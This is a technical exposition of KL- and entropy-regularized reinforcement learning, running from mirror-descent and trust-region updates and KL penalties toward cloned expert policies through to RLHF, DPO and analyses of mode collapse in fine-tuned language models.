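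Leaving future entropy out of the critic removes both the reward for survival and the penalty for reaching a state that requires precise actions. Yu and colleagues tested this variant, SACLite, on 26 simulated tasks. It usually matched or outperformed SAC, including on some tasks whose episodes have no natural end, where the survival effect should not arise. They also tested SACZero, which keeps future entropy but subtracts its running average. SACZero removed much of the survival effect but did worse than SACLite on several tasks, so the entropy reward can distort behavior in other ways too. For finite action sets, *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) reports that removing entropy from the critic prevented the policy's randomness from collapsing and gave strong results without additional tuning. However, as with the Boltzmann average, the equations for the values may no longer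 have a single solution.

A KL penalty toward a chosen reference makes the designer's assumptions explicit. If the reference gives half its probability to each of two outcomes, the number of copies of an action no longer matters. If the reference is a fixed distribution over physical actions, changing the units transforms both the policy and the reference, so the KL divergence stays the same. A uniform reference over the allowed actions also removes the bonus for survival, but it doesn't fix the problem of the narrow winning interval. It lowers the soft values of the good and bad states by the same amount, so the soft optimum still picks the losing half 57% of the time. To correct that choice, the reference must already favor the narrow set of good actions.

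## KL penalties toward earlier policies and toward demonstrations

A reference policy that already favors good actions can come from the agent's own training or from an expert. As in the one-step problem, a penalty toward the agent's previous policy only limits each update, while a penalty toward a fixed policy, such as an imitation of an expert, changes which policy is optimal. Limiting updates with the previous policy makes learning more tolerant of errors in the Q-values. Penalizing divergence from an imitated expert can make learning much faster, but it can also ruin training if the imitation is overconfident in situations the expert never encountered.

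### The mirror-descent update

Suppose that an agent has a policy π_k and Q-values Q_k after k rounds. In each state, it chooses the distribution q that maximizes

E_q[Q_k(s, a)] − β KL(q ‖ π_k(· | s)).

This is the one-step problem with Q_k as the reward and π_k as the reference, so the new policy is

π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) exp(Q_k(s, a)/β).

The update is a form of mirror descent, an optimization method that can measure the length of a step by a divergence such as KL instead of ordinary distance. Applying the same formula to π_k, then to π_{k−1} and so on back to the starting policy gives

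π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_0(a | s) exp([Q_0(s, a) + … + Q_k(s, a)]/β).

If Q_k contains the exact ordinary values of π_k, the update never makes the policy worse. Taking the logarithm of the update and averaging it over the new policy and then over the old one shows that, in each state,

E_new[Q_k] − E_old[Q_k] = β [KL(new ‖ old) + KL(old ‖ new)] ≥ 0.

When the KL penalty is toward the previous round's policy, an action that stays better than another by g gains g/β in log-odds over it every round, without limit. With a fixed reference policy, the same advantage raises the log-odds by g/β only once.

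In the earlier two-state problem, the best ordinary policy switches from A to B and then stays in B. With β = 1 and a uniform starting policy, the first update raises the probability of staying in A to 0.62, as in the first round of soft policy iteration. Later updates lower it to 0.13 by the fifth and 0.01 by the tenth. With a fixed uniform reference and the same β, the probability settles at 0.45.

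### Why summing Q-values cancels errors

The sum of k Q-values is k times their average, so after k rounds from a uniform start, the policy is the softmax of the average Q-value with temperature β/k. If the errors in the estimates are independent, the average is more accurate than a single estimate.

Suppose two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.9, and each estimate is too high or too low by 0.3 with equal probability. An agent that used only its latest estimates would rank the actions wrongly a quarter of the time, however long it trained. Averaging the estimates from 100 rounds reduces this to about 1%. Averaging does not help with errors that repeat. If a network overestimates the second action by 0.2 in every round, the average will also be 0.2 too high.

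In problems with many steps, an error in one round also affects the values computed in later rounds. *Leverage the Average* (2020) proved that the KL penalty still averages errors in this setting. With the KL penalty alone, the bound on the loss in performance depends on the size of the average error, multiplied by the horizon 1/(1 − γ). Standard bounds for value iteration without regularization add up the sizes of the individual errors, so errors of opposite sign cannot cancel, and multiply by the square of the horizon. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 and its square is 10,000. However, with the KL penalty, the effect of the starting values shrinks only as 1/k over k rounds, while in ordinary value iteration it shrinks geometrically.

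The proof assumes that the algorithm can compute each new policy exactly. With a table of Q-values, it only has to keep a running sum. With neural networks, the exact policy depends on every past Q-network, and training a single network to imitate that policy adds errors. *StaQ* (2025) stores only a limited number of recent Q-functions, which is possible because it also uses an entropy bonus that makes older Q-values count for less.

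### Adding entropy gives a moving average

With both an entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward the previous policy, the agent maximizes E_q[Q_k] + α H(q) − β KL(q ‖ π_k). Let w = β/(α + β). The solution is

π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s)^w exp(Q_k(s, a)/(α + β)).

Zorba and Valko describe this kind of update as a geometric interpolation between the old policy, with weight w, and the softmax policy that soft policy iteration would choose. Repeating the update gives the softmax, at temperature α, of a moving average of Q-values, in which the Q-value from j rounds ago has weight (1 − w)wʲ.

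The table shows the trade-off for independent errors of equal size. The third column gives the standard deviation of the moving average's error after many rounds, as a fraction of the error in one estimate. The last column gives the exponent on the starting policy after 100 rounds.

| β/α | w | Remaining error | Exponent on the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 58% | almost 0 |
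| 9 | 0.9 | 23% | 0.00003 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 7% | 0.37 |

In the first row, entropy is the only regularizer, and the policy depends on the latest Q-values alone. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021), which adjusts the KL coefficient to the size of the errors, leaves entropy out for this reason, noting that entropy provides no advantage in error-propagation theory.

Entropy can still help by letting the agent forget its early Q-values. *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2022) studies an agent that can query a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state. With KL alone, the convergence term shrinks like 1/K after K rounds. Adding entropy makes it shrink like wᴷ, provided w is at least γ. The algorithm therefore needs fewer rounds and can use more samples in each, which reduces the noise in its values. It finds a near-optimal policy with close to the fewest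 samples any algorithm could need.

### Trust regions and Munchausen learning

Several well-known algorithms use a version of the mirror-descent update. They differ in what they compare with the old policy and in how they represent the new one.

Relative entropy policy search (REPS, 2010) limits the change in the joint distribution of states and actions. Brekelmans and colleagues distinguish this from the more common penalty on the policy alone. The joint divergence is the average KL divergence between the policies plus the divergence between the distributions of states they visit. If a small change to an early decision leads the agent to different states, REPS also counts the change in the states it visits afterward.

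The REPS solution multiplies the old probability of each state and action by

exp([r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s)]/β)

and rescales the result. The numbers V(s) are multipliers that keep the distribution consistent with the environment's transitions. The formula requires an average over next states, which is hard to compute without a model of the environment. *Logistic Q-Learning* (2020) avoids this by adding a Q-function to the problem. Its algorithm, Q-REPS, derives both the policy update and the loss for training the Q-function from the same regularized objective. Most softmax methods derive only the policy update this way and train their values on the squared Bellman error, a choice with less theoretical support.

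Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the average KL divergence per update. The limit acts like a penalty whose coefficient changes from one update to the next. If all rewards become ten times larger, an update with a fixed penalty coefficient β changes the log-odds ten times as much, while an update with a fixed KL limit stays the same. TRPO measures the divergence from the old policy to the new one, the opposite direction from the mirror-descent formula, but the two divergences are nearly equal for small updates.

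Maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO) separates policy improvement from network training. It first samples actions from the old policy and weights them by exp(Q/β), then trains the new policy to make the heavily weighted actions more likely. The second step minimizes a forward KL divergence, so the new policy tends to spread over all the good actions, while soft actor-critic (SAC) tends to settle on one group of them.

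Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist (2020), in *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning*, obtained the averaging effect without storing an old policy or a sum of Q-functions. They add a multiple of log π(a | s) to the reward in the Q-learning target. Suppose the policy is the softmax of Q/T, and the added term is mT log π(a | s), with m between 0 and 1. The learned Q-values then have the form

Q(s, a) = Q′(s, a) + mT log π_old(a | s),

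where Q′ leaves out the added term for the current action. Taking the softmax gives

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s)^m exp(Q′(s, a)/T).

This is the combined update with w = m, a KL coefficient of mT and an entropy temperature of (1 − m)T. With m = 0.9, the KL coefficient is nine times the entropy temperature. A deep Q-network with this change was competitive on Atari games with more complicated methods that learn the whole distribution of returns.

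The bound in *Leverage the Average* assumes that the KL term appears in both the policy update and the values. Munchausen learning satisfies this condition, but TRPO and MPO leave the KL term out of their values, so the bound does not directly explain their success. *StaQ* analyzes the case where the values include entropy but no KL term, and finds that averaging still reduces the effect of evaluation errors.

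### A general theory of regularized decision processes

Geist and colleagues put these algorithms and those with a fixed regularizer into one framework. They replace the entropy and KL terms with a function Ω of the action probabilities in a state. Ω must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount. The value of a state with Q-values Q is then

Ω*(Q) = max_q {E_q[Q] − Ω(q)}.

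Ω* is the Legendre–Fenchel transform of Ω. Its derivative with respect to an action's Q-value is that action's probability under the best policy. If Ω is the KL penalty, Ω* is the log-average-exponential and its derivatives give the exponential solution.

Some other regularizers can give an action a probability of exactly zero, which the Shannon entropy bonus never does. For the three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0, a bonus of 0.1 × (1 − Σ q(a)²), which is a multiple of the Tsallis entropy, makes the best probabilities 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The Shannon entropy bonus with α = 0.1 makes them 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003.

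The proof that the soft backup is a contraction used only two properties of log-sum-exp. Adding a constant to every Q-value adds the same constant to the result, and raising a Q-value never lowers the result. Every Ω* has both properties, so for any fixed Ω in the class, regularized value iteration and policy iteration converge to the optimum of the regularized problem. Geist and colleagues treat mirror descent separately because its Ω measures the divergence from the latest policy and so changes in every round.

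Guarantees for a fixed reference also require the penalty to stay finite. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) proves that policy iteration with a KL penalty toward a prior policy converges if the KL divergence is bounded. A Gaussian reference with positive variance formally meets this condition, but if the variance is tiny, the bound can be too large to be useful in practice.

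### Learning from demonstrations

Expert demonstrations are a common source of a fixed reference. Behavioral cloning trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. A few demonstrations are rarely enough to produce a good policy this way, so the agent continues to learn by trial and error, with a KL penalty for departing from the clone. (Fine-tuning of language models uses a similar penalty, with the base model as the reference.)

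The potential gain is large when rewards are rare. In the earlier task that requires 20 correct binary choices in a row, a clone that makes each choice correctly 90% of the time succeeds about once in eight attempts, while random play succeeds about once in a million. An agent that stays close to the clone soon finds the reward and can then improve on the clone.

This works only if the penalty is stronger where the clone is more reliable. For a clone with Gaussian actions, the variance controls the strength. A narrow Gaussian heavily penalizes actions far from its mean, while a wide one allows the agent to explore. The variance should therefore be larger in states unlike those in the demonstrations.

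### The clone becomes overconfident

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found the opposite pattern in neural-network clones. They trained a clone to open a door with a simulated robot hand and plotted its variance over a two-dimensional summary of the states. The variance was small near the expert's trajectories and fell almost to zero away from them. Across five training runs, the variance in the unfamiliar states kept falling during training.

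Behavioral cloning usually maximizes the likelihood of the expert's actions. This objective depends only on states in the demonstrations, so it does not require a large variance elsewhere. Rudner and colleagues explain that training uses the network's limited capacity to fit the demonstrations, and that the network's predictions can collapse to near-certainty in other states.

For a learned policy with mean m and standard deviation σ and a reference with mean m₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the KL divergence is

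log(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (m − m₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − ½.

As σ₀ shrinks, the middle term grows like 1/σ₀². So does the gradient, because the policy update includes the slope of −β log π_ref(a | s) with respect to the action, which is β(a − m₀)/σ₀². The table shows both effects for a policy with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean 0.1 away from the reference mean. The last column gives the slope at an action 0.1 away from the reference mean, with β = 1.

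| Reference variance σ₀² | Reference width σ₀ | KL divergence | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.005 | 0.071 | 1.2 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 8.3 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 97 | 1,000 |

The divergence in the last row is about 47 even if the two means agree, because the learned policy's standard deviation is ten times that of the reference. The penalty therefore discourages random exploration as well as changes in the mean.

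Limiting gradient size would prevent overflow during training, but the optimum would still be wrong. Suppose the clone's mean action is 0, the best action is 0.5, and exp(Q/β) is a Gaussian around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the clone also has a standard deviation of 0.1, the optimal regularized policy has a mean of 0.25. If the clone's standard deviation is 0.01, that mean is 0.005, so the policy almost copies the clone even though the best action is 0.5.

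The critic spreads the problem to other states. Its targets include future KL penalties, so it assigns low values to states where the cloned policy is overconfident, even if they offer a high reward, and to actions that lead to those states. Rudner and colleagues found that the gradients for training the Q-function also exploded as the reference policy's variance fell.

### Changing only the variance

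To isolate the effect of variance, Rudner and colleagues fixed the clone's mean at a function that achieved 60% of the optimal performance. They set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state and trained agents on simulated walking robots. Lower variances led to larger KL penalties and policy gradients, unstable training and lower returns. At variances below 0.001, the gradients became too large for the computer to represent.

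The reference mean was the same each time, so poor predictions of the expert's average action cannot explain the differences. But using the same variance in every state simplifies the problem, because dividing β by ten would offset most of the effect of dividing that variance by ten. If the variance collapses only in unfamiliar states, no single β works well, because a value low enough for those states makes the penalty too weak near the demonstrations.

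Rudner and colleagues therefore also compared realistic variance functions on the door task. All the references had the same mean, taken from a policy that opened the door about 80% of the time. With variances from neural-network methods, the trained agents peaked at success rates of 20% or less and then got worse. With a variance that increased away from the demonstrations, the agent succeeded almost every time. This is the strongest evidence that the variance caused the failure.

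### Why a variance floor is not enough

Keeping the reference variance above a minimum is not enough to fix this. The neural-network references in the door comparison had a floor of about 0.01 and still failed. A floor limits how large the penalty can become, but if the variance is at the floor in unfamiliar states, the penalty there is at least as strong as near the demonstrations. It still pulls the agent toward the clone's actions, which the demonstrations don't support in those states.

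Other ways of making the clone less certain also fell short:

- An entropy bonus during cloning raised the variance somewhat, but it remained higher near the demonstrations than elsewhere. Isolated patches of high variance also appeared away from the data.
- Penalizing large network weights did not correct the pattern, and too strong a penalty made the clone fit the demonstrations poorly.
- Combining several networks, each with its own mean and variance, only partly prevented the collapse.
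- A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so the gradient grows like 1/σ₀ instead of 1/σ₀². Its width still shrank away from the data. It did slightly better than SAC on the Ant robot, but on the two hand tasks the agent learned nothing useful.

### A reference that becomes less certain away from the data

Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts similar actions in similar states and becomes less certain as it moves away from the data. A function k(s, s′), called the kernel, defines the similarity between two states. With demonstration states S and actions A, a prior mean of zero and noise variance n, the reference has

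mean: k(s, S) [k(S, S) + nI]⁻¹ A,

variance: k(s, s) − k(s, S) [k(S, S) + nI]⁻¹ k(S, s),

where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose there is one demonstrated state, n = 0.01, and the kernel is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where d is the distance between states and ℓ is a chosen length. The variance is about 0.01 at the demonstrated state, 0.64 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. The penalty on a given departure from the mean is therefore about one hundredth as large at 2ℓ as at the demonstrated state.

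They combined this reference with an ordinary actor-critic algorithm and a fixed β for each group of tasks. On three simulated walking robots, with 15 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, the resulting method learned faster and achieved higher returns than the methods they compared it with. One of these, BRAC, used the same actor-critic algorithm with a neural-network clone as its reference, and leveled off at a lower return.

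On the two hand tasks, opening a door and rotating a pen to match a target, the agent received a reward only for completing the task and had 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each. On the door task, it reached a stable success rate of 90% within 100,000 interactions. AWAC, the best earlier method, needed four times as many and was less stable. On the pen task, the new method did at least as well as the alternatives.

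Some neural-network references worked well on the HalfCheetah robot. With all 15 demonstrations, ensembles of networks and networks with dropout were competitive with the Gaussian process and improved on earlier methods. With only one demonstration, they fell further behind the Gaussian process, which did as well as it had with all 15.

### What the Gaussian process costs

The basic method for fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, and evaluating the reference during training takes time proportional to the square. Rudner and colleagues measured the average time for an epoch of 1,000 training batches on a single graphics card.

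| Task | Data points | Neural-network reference | Gaussian-process reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 12.0 s | 16.1 s |
| HalfCheetah | 5,000 | 11.6 s | 18.3 s |
| HalfCheetah | 15,000 | 12.0 s | 46.5 s |
| Door | 1,000 | 19.6 s | 23.8 s |
| Door | 5,000 | 19.6 s | 33.6 s |

With 15,000 points, each epoch takes nearly four times as long, an increase they call modest. Since one demonstration was enough on HalfCheetah, an engineer could use 1,000 points there, which would make each epoch only a third longer. On the door task, the full set of demonstrations makes each epoch about 70% longer, but the agent needs far fewer interactions than AWAC, which matters more than epoch time on a physical robot.

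The designer must also choose the kernel. Rudner and colleagues used a smooth one for the walking robots and a rougher one for the hand, where contact with objects causes abrupt changes. The kernel must assign low similarity to states where the expert's actions would be a poor guide. But if it makes the reference too uncertain, the penalty barely restrains the agent in new situations, even if the reward there is wrong. Judging similarity is much harder for camera images, because two images can differ in most of their pixels and still require the same action. Rudner and colleagues left image inputs to future work.

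## KL-regularized fine-tuning of language models and the diversity of its optimum

A language model is also a policy, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reference policy is usually the model before fine-tuning. A KL penalty toward that model became a standard part of training on human preferences, partly because researchers expected it to keep the answers varied. The formula for the target distribution lets us check whether the exact optimum is diverse.

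### From melodies to human feedback

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied KL control to networks that generate melodies and molecules one symbol at a time. A network that has only learned to predict the next note tends to wander and repeat itself. Rules of music theory can correct this, but they capture only part of what makes a melody good, and training on them alone can overwrite what the network learned from real music. Jaques and colleagues therefore kept a frozen copy p of the original network and maximized

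E_q[r]/c − KL(q ‖ p),

where q is the new distribution over whole sequences. Multiplying by c shows that c is the KL coefficient β.

They also tried adding only log p to the reward. This reward favors sequences that are likely under the original network, but its optimal policy is deterministic. The KL penalty also includes an entropy bonus, since −KL(q ‖ p) = H(q) + E_q[log p]. Listeners found the new method's melodies significantly more pleasing than the original network's.

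Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the same penalty on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Human labelers picked the best of four continuations of a text, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. PPO then trained the language model on the reward

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)],

where x is the prompt and y the answer. The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the reverse KL. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the model close to texts on which the reward model is valid, and it keeps the writing coherent and on topic, which the labelers were not judging in the style tasks.

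The summarization runs used a β of 0.1 or 0.03, with rewards scaled to a variance of 1 under the original model. Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so the style tasks used a β that changed during training to reach a target divergence of 6 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. Labelers preferred the model tuned on 5,000 human comparisons to the original 86% of the time for description and 88% for sentiment.

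The KL divergence from the original model π_ref limits how far the answers can narrow. A model that always gives the same answer y to a prompt x has a divergence of −log π_ref(y | x). For this divergence to be 10 nats, the original model must give y a probability of about 1 in 22,000. For a 24-token continuation, that is a geometric mean of 66% per token, and tokens in fiction are rarely that predictable.

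This procedure, which usually follows supervised training on good answers, became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to the online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

### The base model as a prior

Without the penalty, the optimal policy gives only the answers with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that neither a perfect reward nor perfect exploration would prevent it. The penalty turns the problem into a Bayesian update:

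posterior(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

The base model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the posterior is the target distribution. Training is then variational inference, as in Levine's treatment of control.

Adding a token to a text has a deterministic outcome, so conditioning on high reward does not cause the excessive risk-taking that it causes when transitions are random. A commenter on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, the forum version of the paper, raised the case of a model that queries a search engine or talks with a person during training. The answers then come from the environment, and the model should not treat them as something it can choose.

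Under the Bayesian reading, the target distribution can be chosen separately from the method of reaching it. Rejection sampling, for example, reaches it without training. It draws answers from the base model and accepts each one with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The accepted answers follow the posterior exactly. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, β is small, and the base model is right 10% of the time, this takes about ten draws per accepted answer.

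Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF works more because it matches a distribution than because it maximizes reward. Maximizing reward without the KL penalty makes language models degenerate. Methods that minimize a forward KL to a similar target give comparable results, although they are not reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing β. It also does not explain why reward in RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

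### Direct preference optimization

The formula for the target can also be solved for the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to train on human preferences without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x),

where π* is the target distribution for the reward r. Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, which is too expensive to compute. But the usual model of human preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the difference between two rewards:

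P(labeler prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

Both answers have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. Replacing π* with the policy π that is being trained gives the probability of each human choice in terms of π alone. Direct preference optimization (DPO) maximizes the likelihood of those choices by minimizing

−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]),

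averaged over the data, where y_w is the answer the labeler preferred and y_l is the other one.

Each gradient step raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l, with more weight on pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. They also proved that the change of variables loses no generality, because every reward function equals one of the form β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

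The derivation also implies that the optimum can strongly amplify a preference. If labelers prefer one answer to another three times out of four, the rewards differ by log 3. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the base model's odds of giving the preferred answer over the other by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If every labeler prefers the same answer, the best-fitting reward difference is infinite, and the optimum gives the other answer zero probability at any β.

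### How concentrated the exact optimum is

Rafailov et al. and Korbak et al. write that the KL term preserves diversity. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) examines the target distribution and reaches the opposite conclusion. The paper calls a distribution multimodal if all high-reward answers have high probability, and it uses the odds formula from the one-step problem to test whether the target is multimodal. In that formula, the target's odds of y₁ over y₂ are the base model's odds times exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

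Suppose the base model assigns two answers equal probability, and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the better answer is e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other in the target distribution. An entropy bonus with the same coefficient gives the same ratio. The ratio depends heavily on β, however, and at β = 0.1 it is only about 2.7.

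If two answers have the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the base model's odds between them at every β. Equal rewards are usual in mathematics and programming, where an automatic check gives every correct answer a reward of 1. If one correct solution is a million times as likely as another under the base model, it is also a million times as likely under the optimal policy, however small β is.

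When both rewards and base probabilities differ, β decides which answer wins. In one of their simulations with 100 possible outputs, the base model is about 6.7 times as likely to give an answer worth 0.75 as one worth 1.0. The two are equally likely in the target when

β = (1.0 − 0.75)/log 6.7 ≈ 0.13.

In the simulation, the preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted. By the same formula, neither answer is more than three times as likely as the other when β is between about 0.08 and 0.31. The imbalance grows as β moves further outside that range.

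In the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude that the objective causes collapse by construction, whichever algorithm optimizes it. One of their experiments suggests that the algorithm matters too. They asked a language model with 3 billion parameters to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both numbers equally. Across many values of β, the model ended up giving only one number in all but one of the runs, usually 1, which the base model favored.

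Because the rewards were equal, the exact optimum would have kept the base model's odds between the two numbers. It would produce only one number if those odds were already extreme, and it would never make the base model's less likely number the more likely one. So in at least some runs, training must have narrowed the answers beyond what the objective required.

### Why "reverse KL seeks modes" is the wrong diagnosis

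GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible model can match every peak of a target distribution. Reverse and forward KL then both reach their minimum of zero when the model equals the target, so a lack of diversity in the result must come from the target. A common explanation for lost diversity is instead that minimizing reverse KL makes a model pick one peak, while minimizing forward KL makes it cover all of them. This is true when a policy cannot represent the target, as with the Gaussian that had to pass an obstacle on one side or the other.

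Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one changes the target. For finite rewards, and if the base model can produce at least one of the best answers, the new optimum is

β ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is the number above the maximum reward that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep the base model's odds. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that the gradient of this objective is generally not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so the intuition about covering every peak does not carry over.

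The forward penalty concentrates probability much more slowly. The table shows both formulas applied to the three actions from earlier, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0 and a uniform reference.

| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00003 | 0.74, 0.23, 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995, 0.00005, almost 0 | 0.964, 0.032, 0.003 |

At β = 0.001, the forward penalty makes the first action about 300 times as likely as the second, while the reverse penalty makes it e¹⁰⁰ times as likely. However, the forward penalty also gives the worst action a higher probability than the reverse penalty does.

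### Possible, proportional or equally likely

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that KL and entropy regularization prevent mode collapse. If the base model gives every answer some probability, so does the regularized optimum, because the exponential of a finite reward is never zero. This doesn't contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, who require good answers to have a high probability rather than just a nonzero one. At odds of e¹⁰⁰ to 1, a model generating a billion answers per second would take about 10²⁷ years to produce the less likely answer once.

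For binary rewards, Dymetman's standard is the "filtered model", which is the base model restricted to correct answers and rescaled. This is the small-β limit from the one-step problem. Dymetman shows that, among all distributions that are always correct, the filtered model is the closest to the base model in reverse KL. The divergence is −log A, where A is the base model's probability of being correct, so it is about 2.3 nats for a base model that is right 10% of the time.

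Suppose a base model gives correct answer A 45% of the time, correct answer B 5% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. The filtered model gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. This is ideal by Dymetman's standard, because it keeps the base model's nine-to-one ratio of A to B. GX-Chen and colleagues would want B to be about as likely as A. The proof of nonzero probability would hold even if B appeared once in a trillion answers.

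The choice of standard matters when researchers measure diversity by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Dymetman notes that models trained on binary rewards sometimes score below their base model when k is large. The exact optimum could not cause this on the problems used for training. It raises the probability of a correct answer from A to

A e^(1/β)/(1 − A + A e^(1/β))

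on every problem that the base model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and pass@k rises with that probability for every k. A drop below the base model must therefore come from failing to reach the optimum, or from how the training affects other problems.

### When a model cannot represent the filtered distribution

Dymetman attributes the failure mainly to the limits of the model. A language model can easily learn to repeat one correct text by making each token in that text nearly certain. Reproducing the filtered model is much harder, because each token's probability has to reflect how likely every possible continuation is to be correct. For some simple checks, no model that writes one token at a time can do this exactly.

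If the target is out of reach, training has to choose among imperfect policies. The objective ranks two policies π and π′ by

J(π′) − J(π) = [μ(π′) − μ(π)] − β [KL(π′ ‖ ref) − KL(π ‖ ref)],

where μ is the share of correct answers. When β is small, a slight advantage in correctness outweighs a large loss of diversity. Dymetman compares a policy that is correct 93% of the time, with nearly the filtered model's proportions, to one that is correct 98% of the time but gives a single answer in 88% of cases. Below a β of about 0.064, the objective prefers the second.

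Dymetman also tested the argument on texts of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A text is correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27 possible texts and about 35% of the base model's output. The third token depends on both earlier tokens in the base model but only on the second in the trained policy, so the policy cannot use the first token to determine a matching third. At β = 0.2, 97% of the trained policy's outputs were 000, 111 or 222. At β = 0.1, 97% were 000. The policy's entropy eventually fell to 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model.

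The limits of this policy explain only part of the collapse. To be correct every time, it must always follow a given middle token with the same last token, so it can produce at most three of the nine correct texts. But this does not force it from three texts down to one. A policy that always copies the previous token, and chooses the first token in suitable proportions, is also always correct and has a lower KL divergence from the base model than a policy that always produces 000. The mixture therefore scores higher on the objective, but gradient ascent failed to find it.

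Dymetman reports a similar problem with a policy that can represent the filtered model exactly. At small β, the policy still collapsed when trained by gradient ascent from the base model, because strong early pressure toward correct answers drove it toward a single text. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Diversity therefore depends on how entropy falls during training as well as on the shape of the target.

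### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Among the answers whose reward reaches a chosen threshold, it takes the one that the base model finds most likely, z, as an anchor. It then changes the reward of every other good answer y to

r(z) + β log[ref(z)/ref(y)].

The ref(y) term cancels in the target, so every good answer gets the same weight, ref(z) exp(r(z)/β). Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. An equivalent approach changes the penalty instead of the reward, using ref(z) in place of ref(y) for good answers. Their penalty then reduces to an entropy bonus and a constant, and the ordinary KL penalty applies only to the remaining answers.

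A simpler option is to add an entropy bonus everywhere. As in the combined update toward an earlier policy, the reference probabilities then enter the target with an exponent of β/(α + β), which brings the base model's odds between equally rewarded answers closer to even. But the exponent also weakens the base model's preference for sensible text over nonsense. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10¹¹³ texts of 24 tokens, so even a tiny increase in the probability of each nonsensical text can add up.

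*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that mode collapse comes from maximizing expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the policy's current probability of that outcome. If the scaled reward is treated as a constant when computing the gradient, the update increases Σ r(y) log π(y), which is highest when probabilities are proportional to rewards. The KL term is then needed only to keep the model near its reference.

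The table gives the optimum of each objective for the example with two correct answers.

| Objective | A | B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00005 |
| KL penalty and entropy bonus, α = β = 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00004 |
| MARA, β = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00003 |
| Reward divided by probability, no KL penalty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

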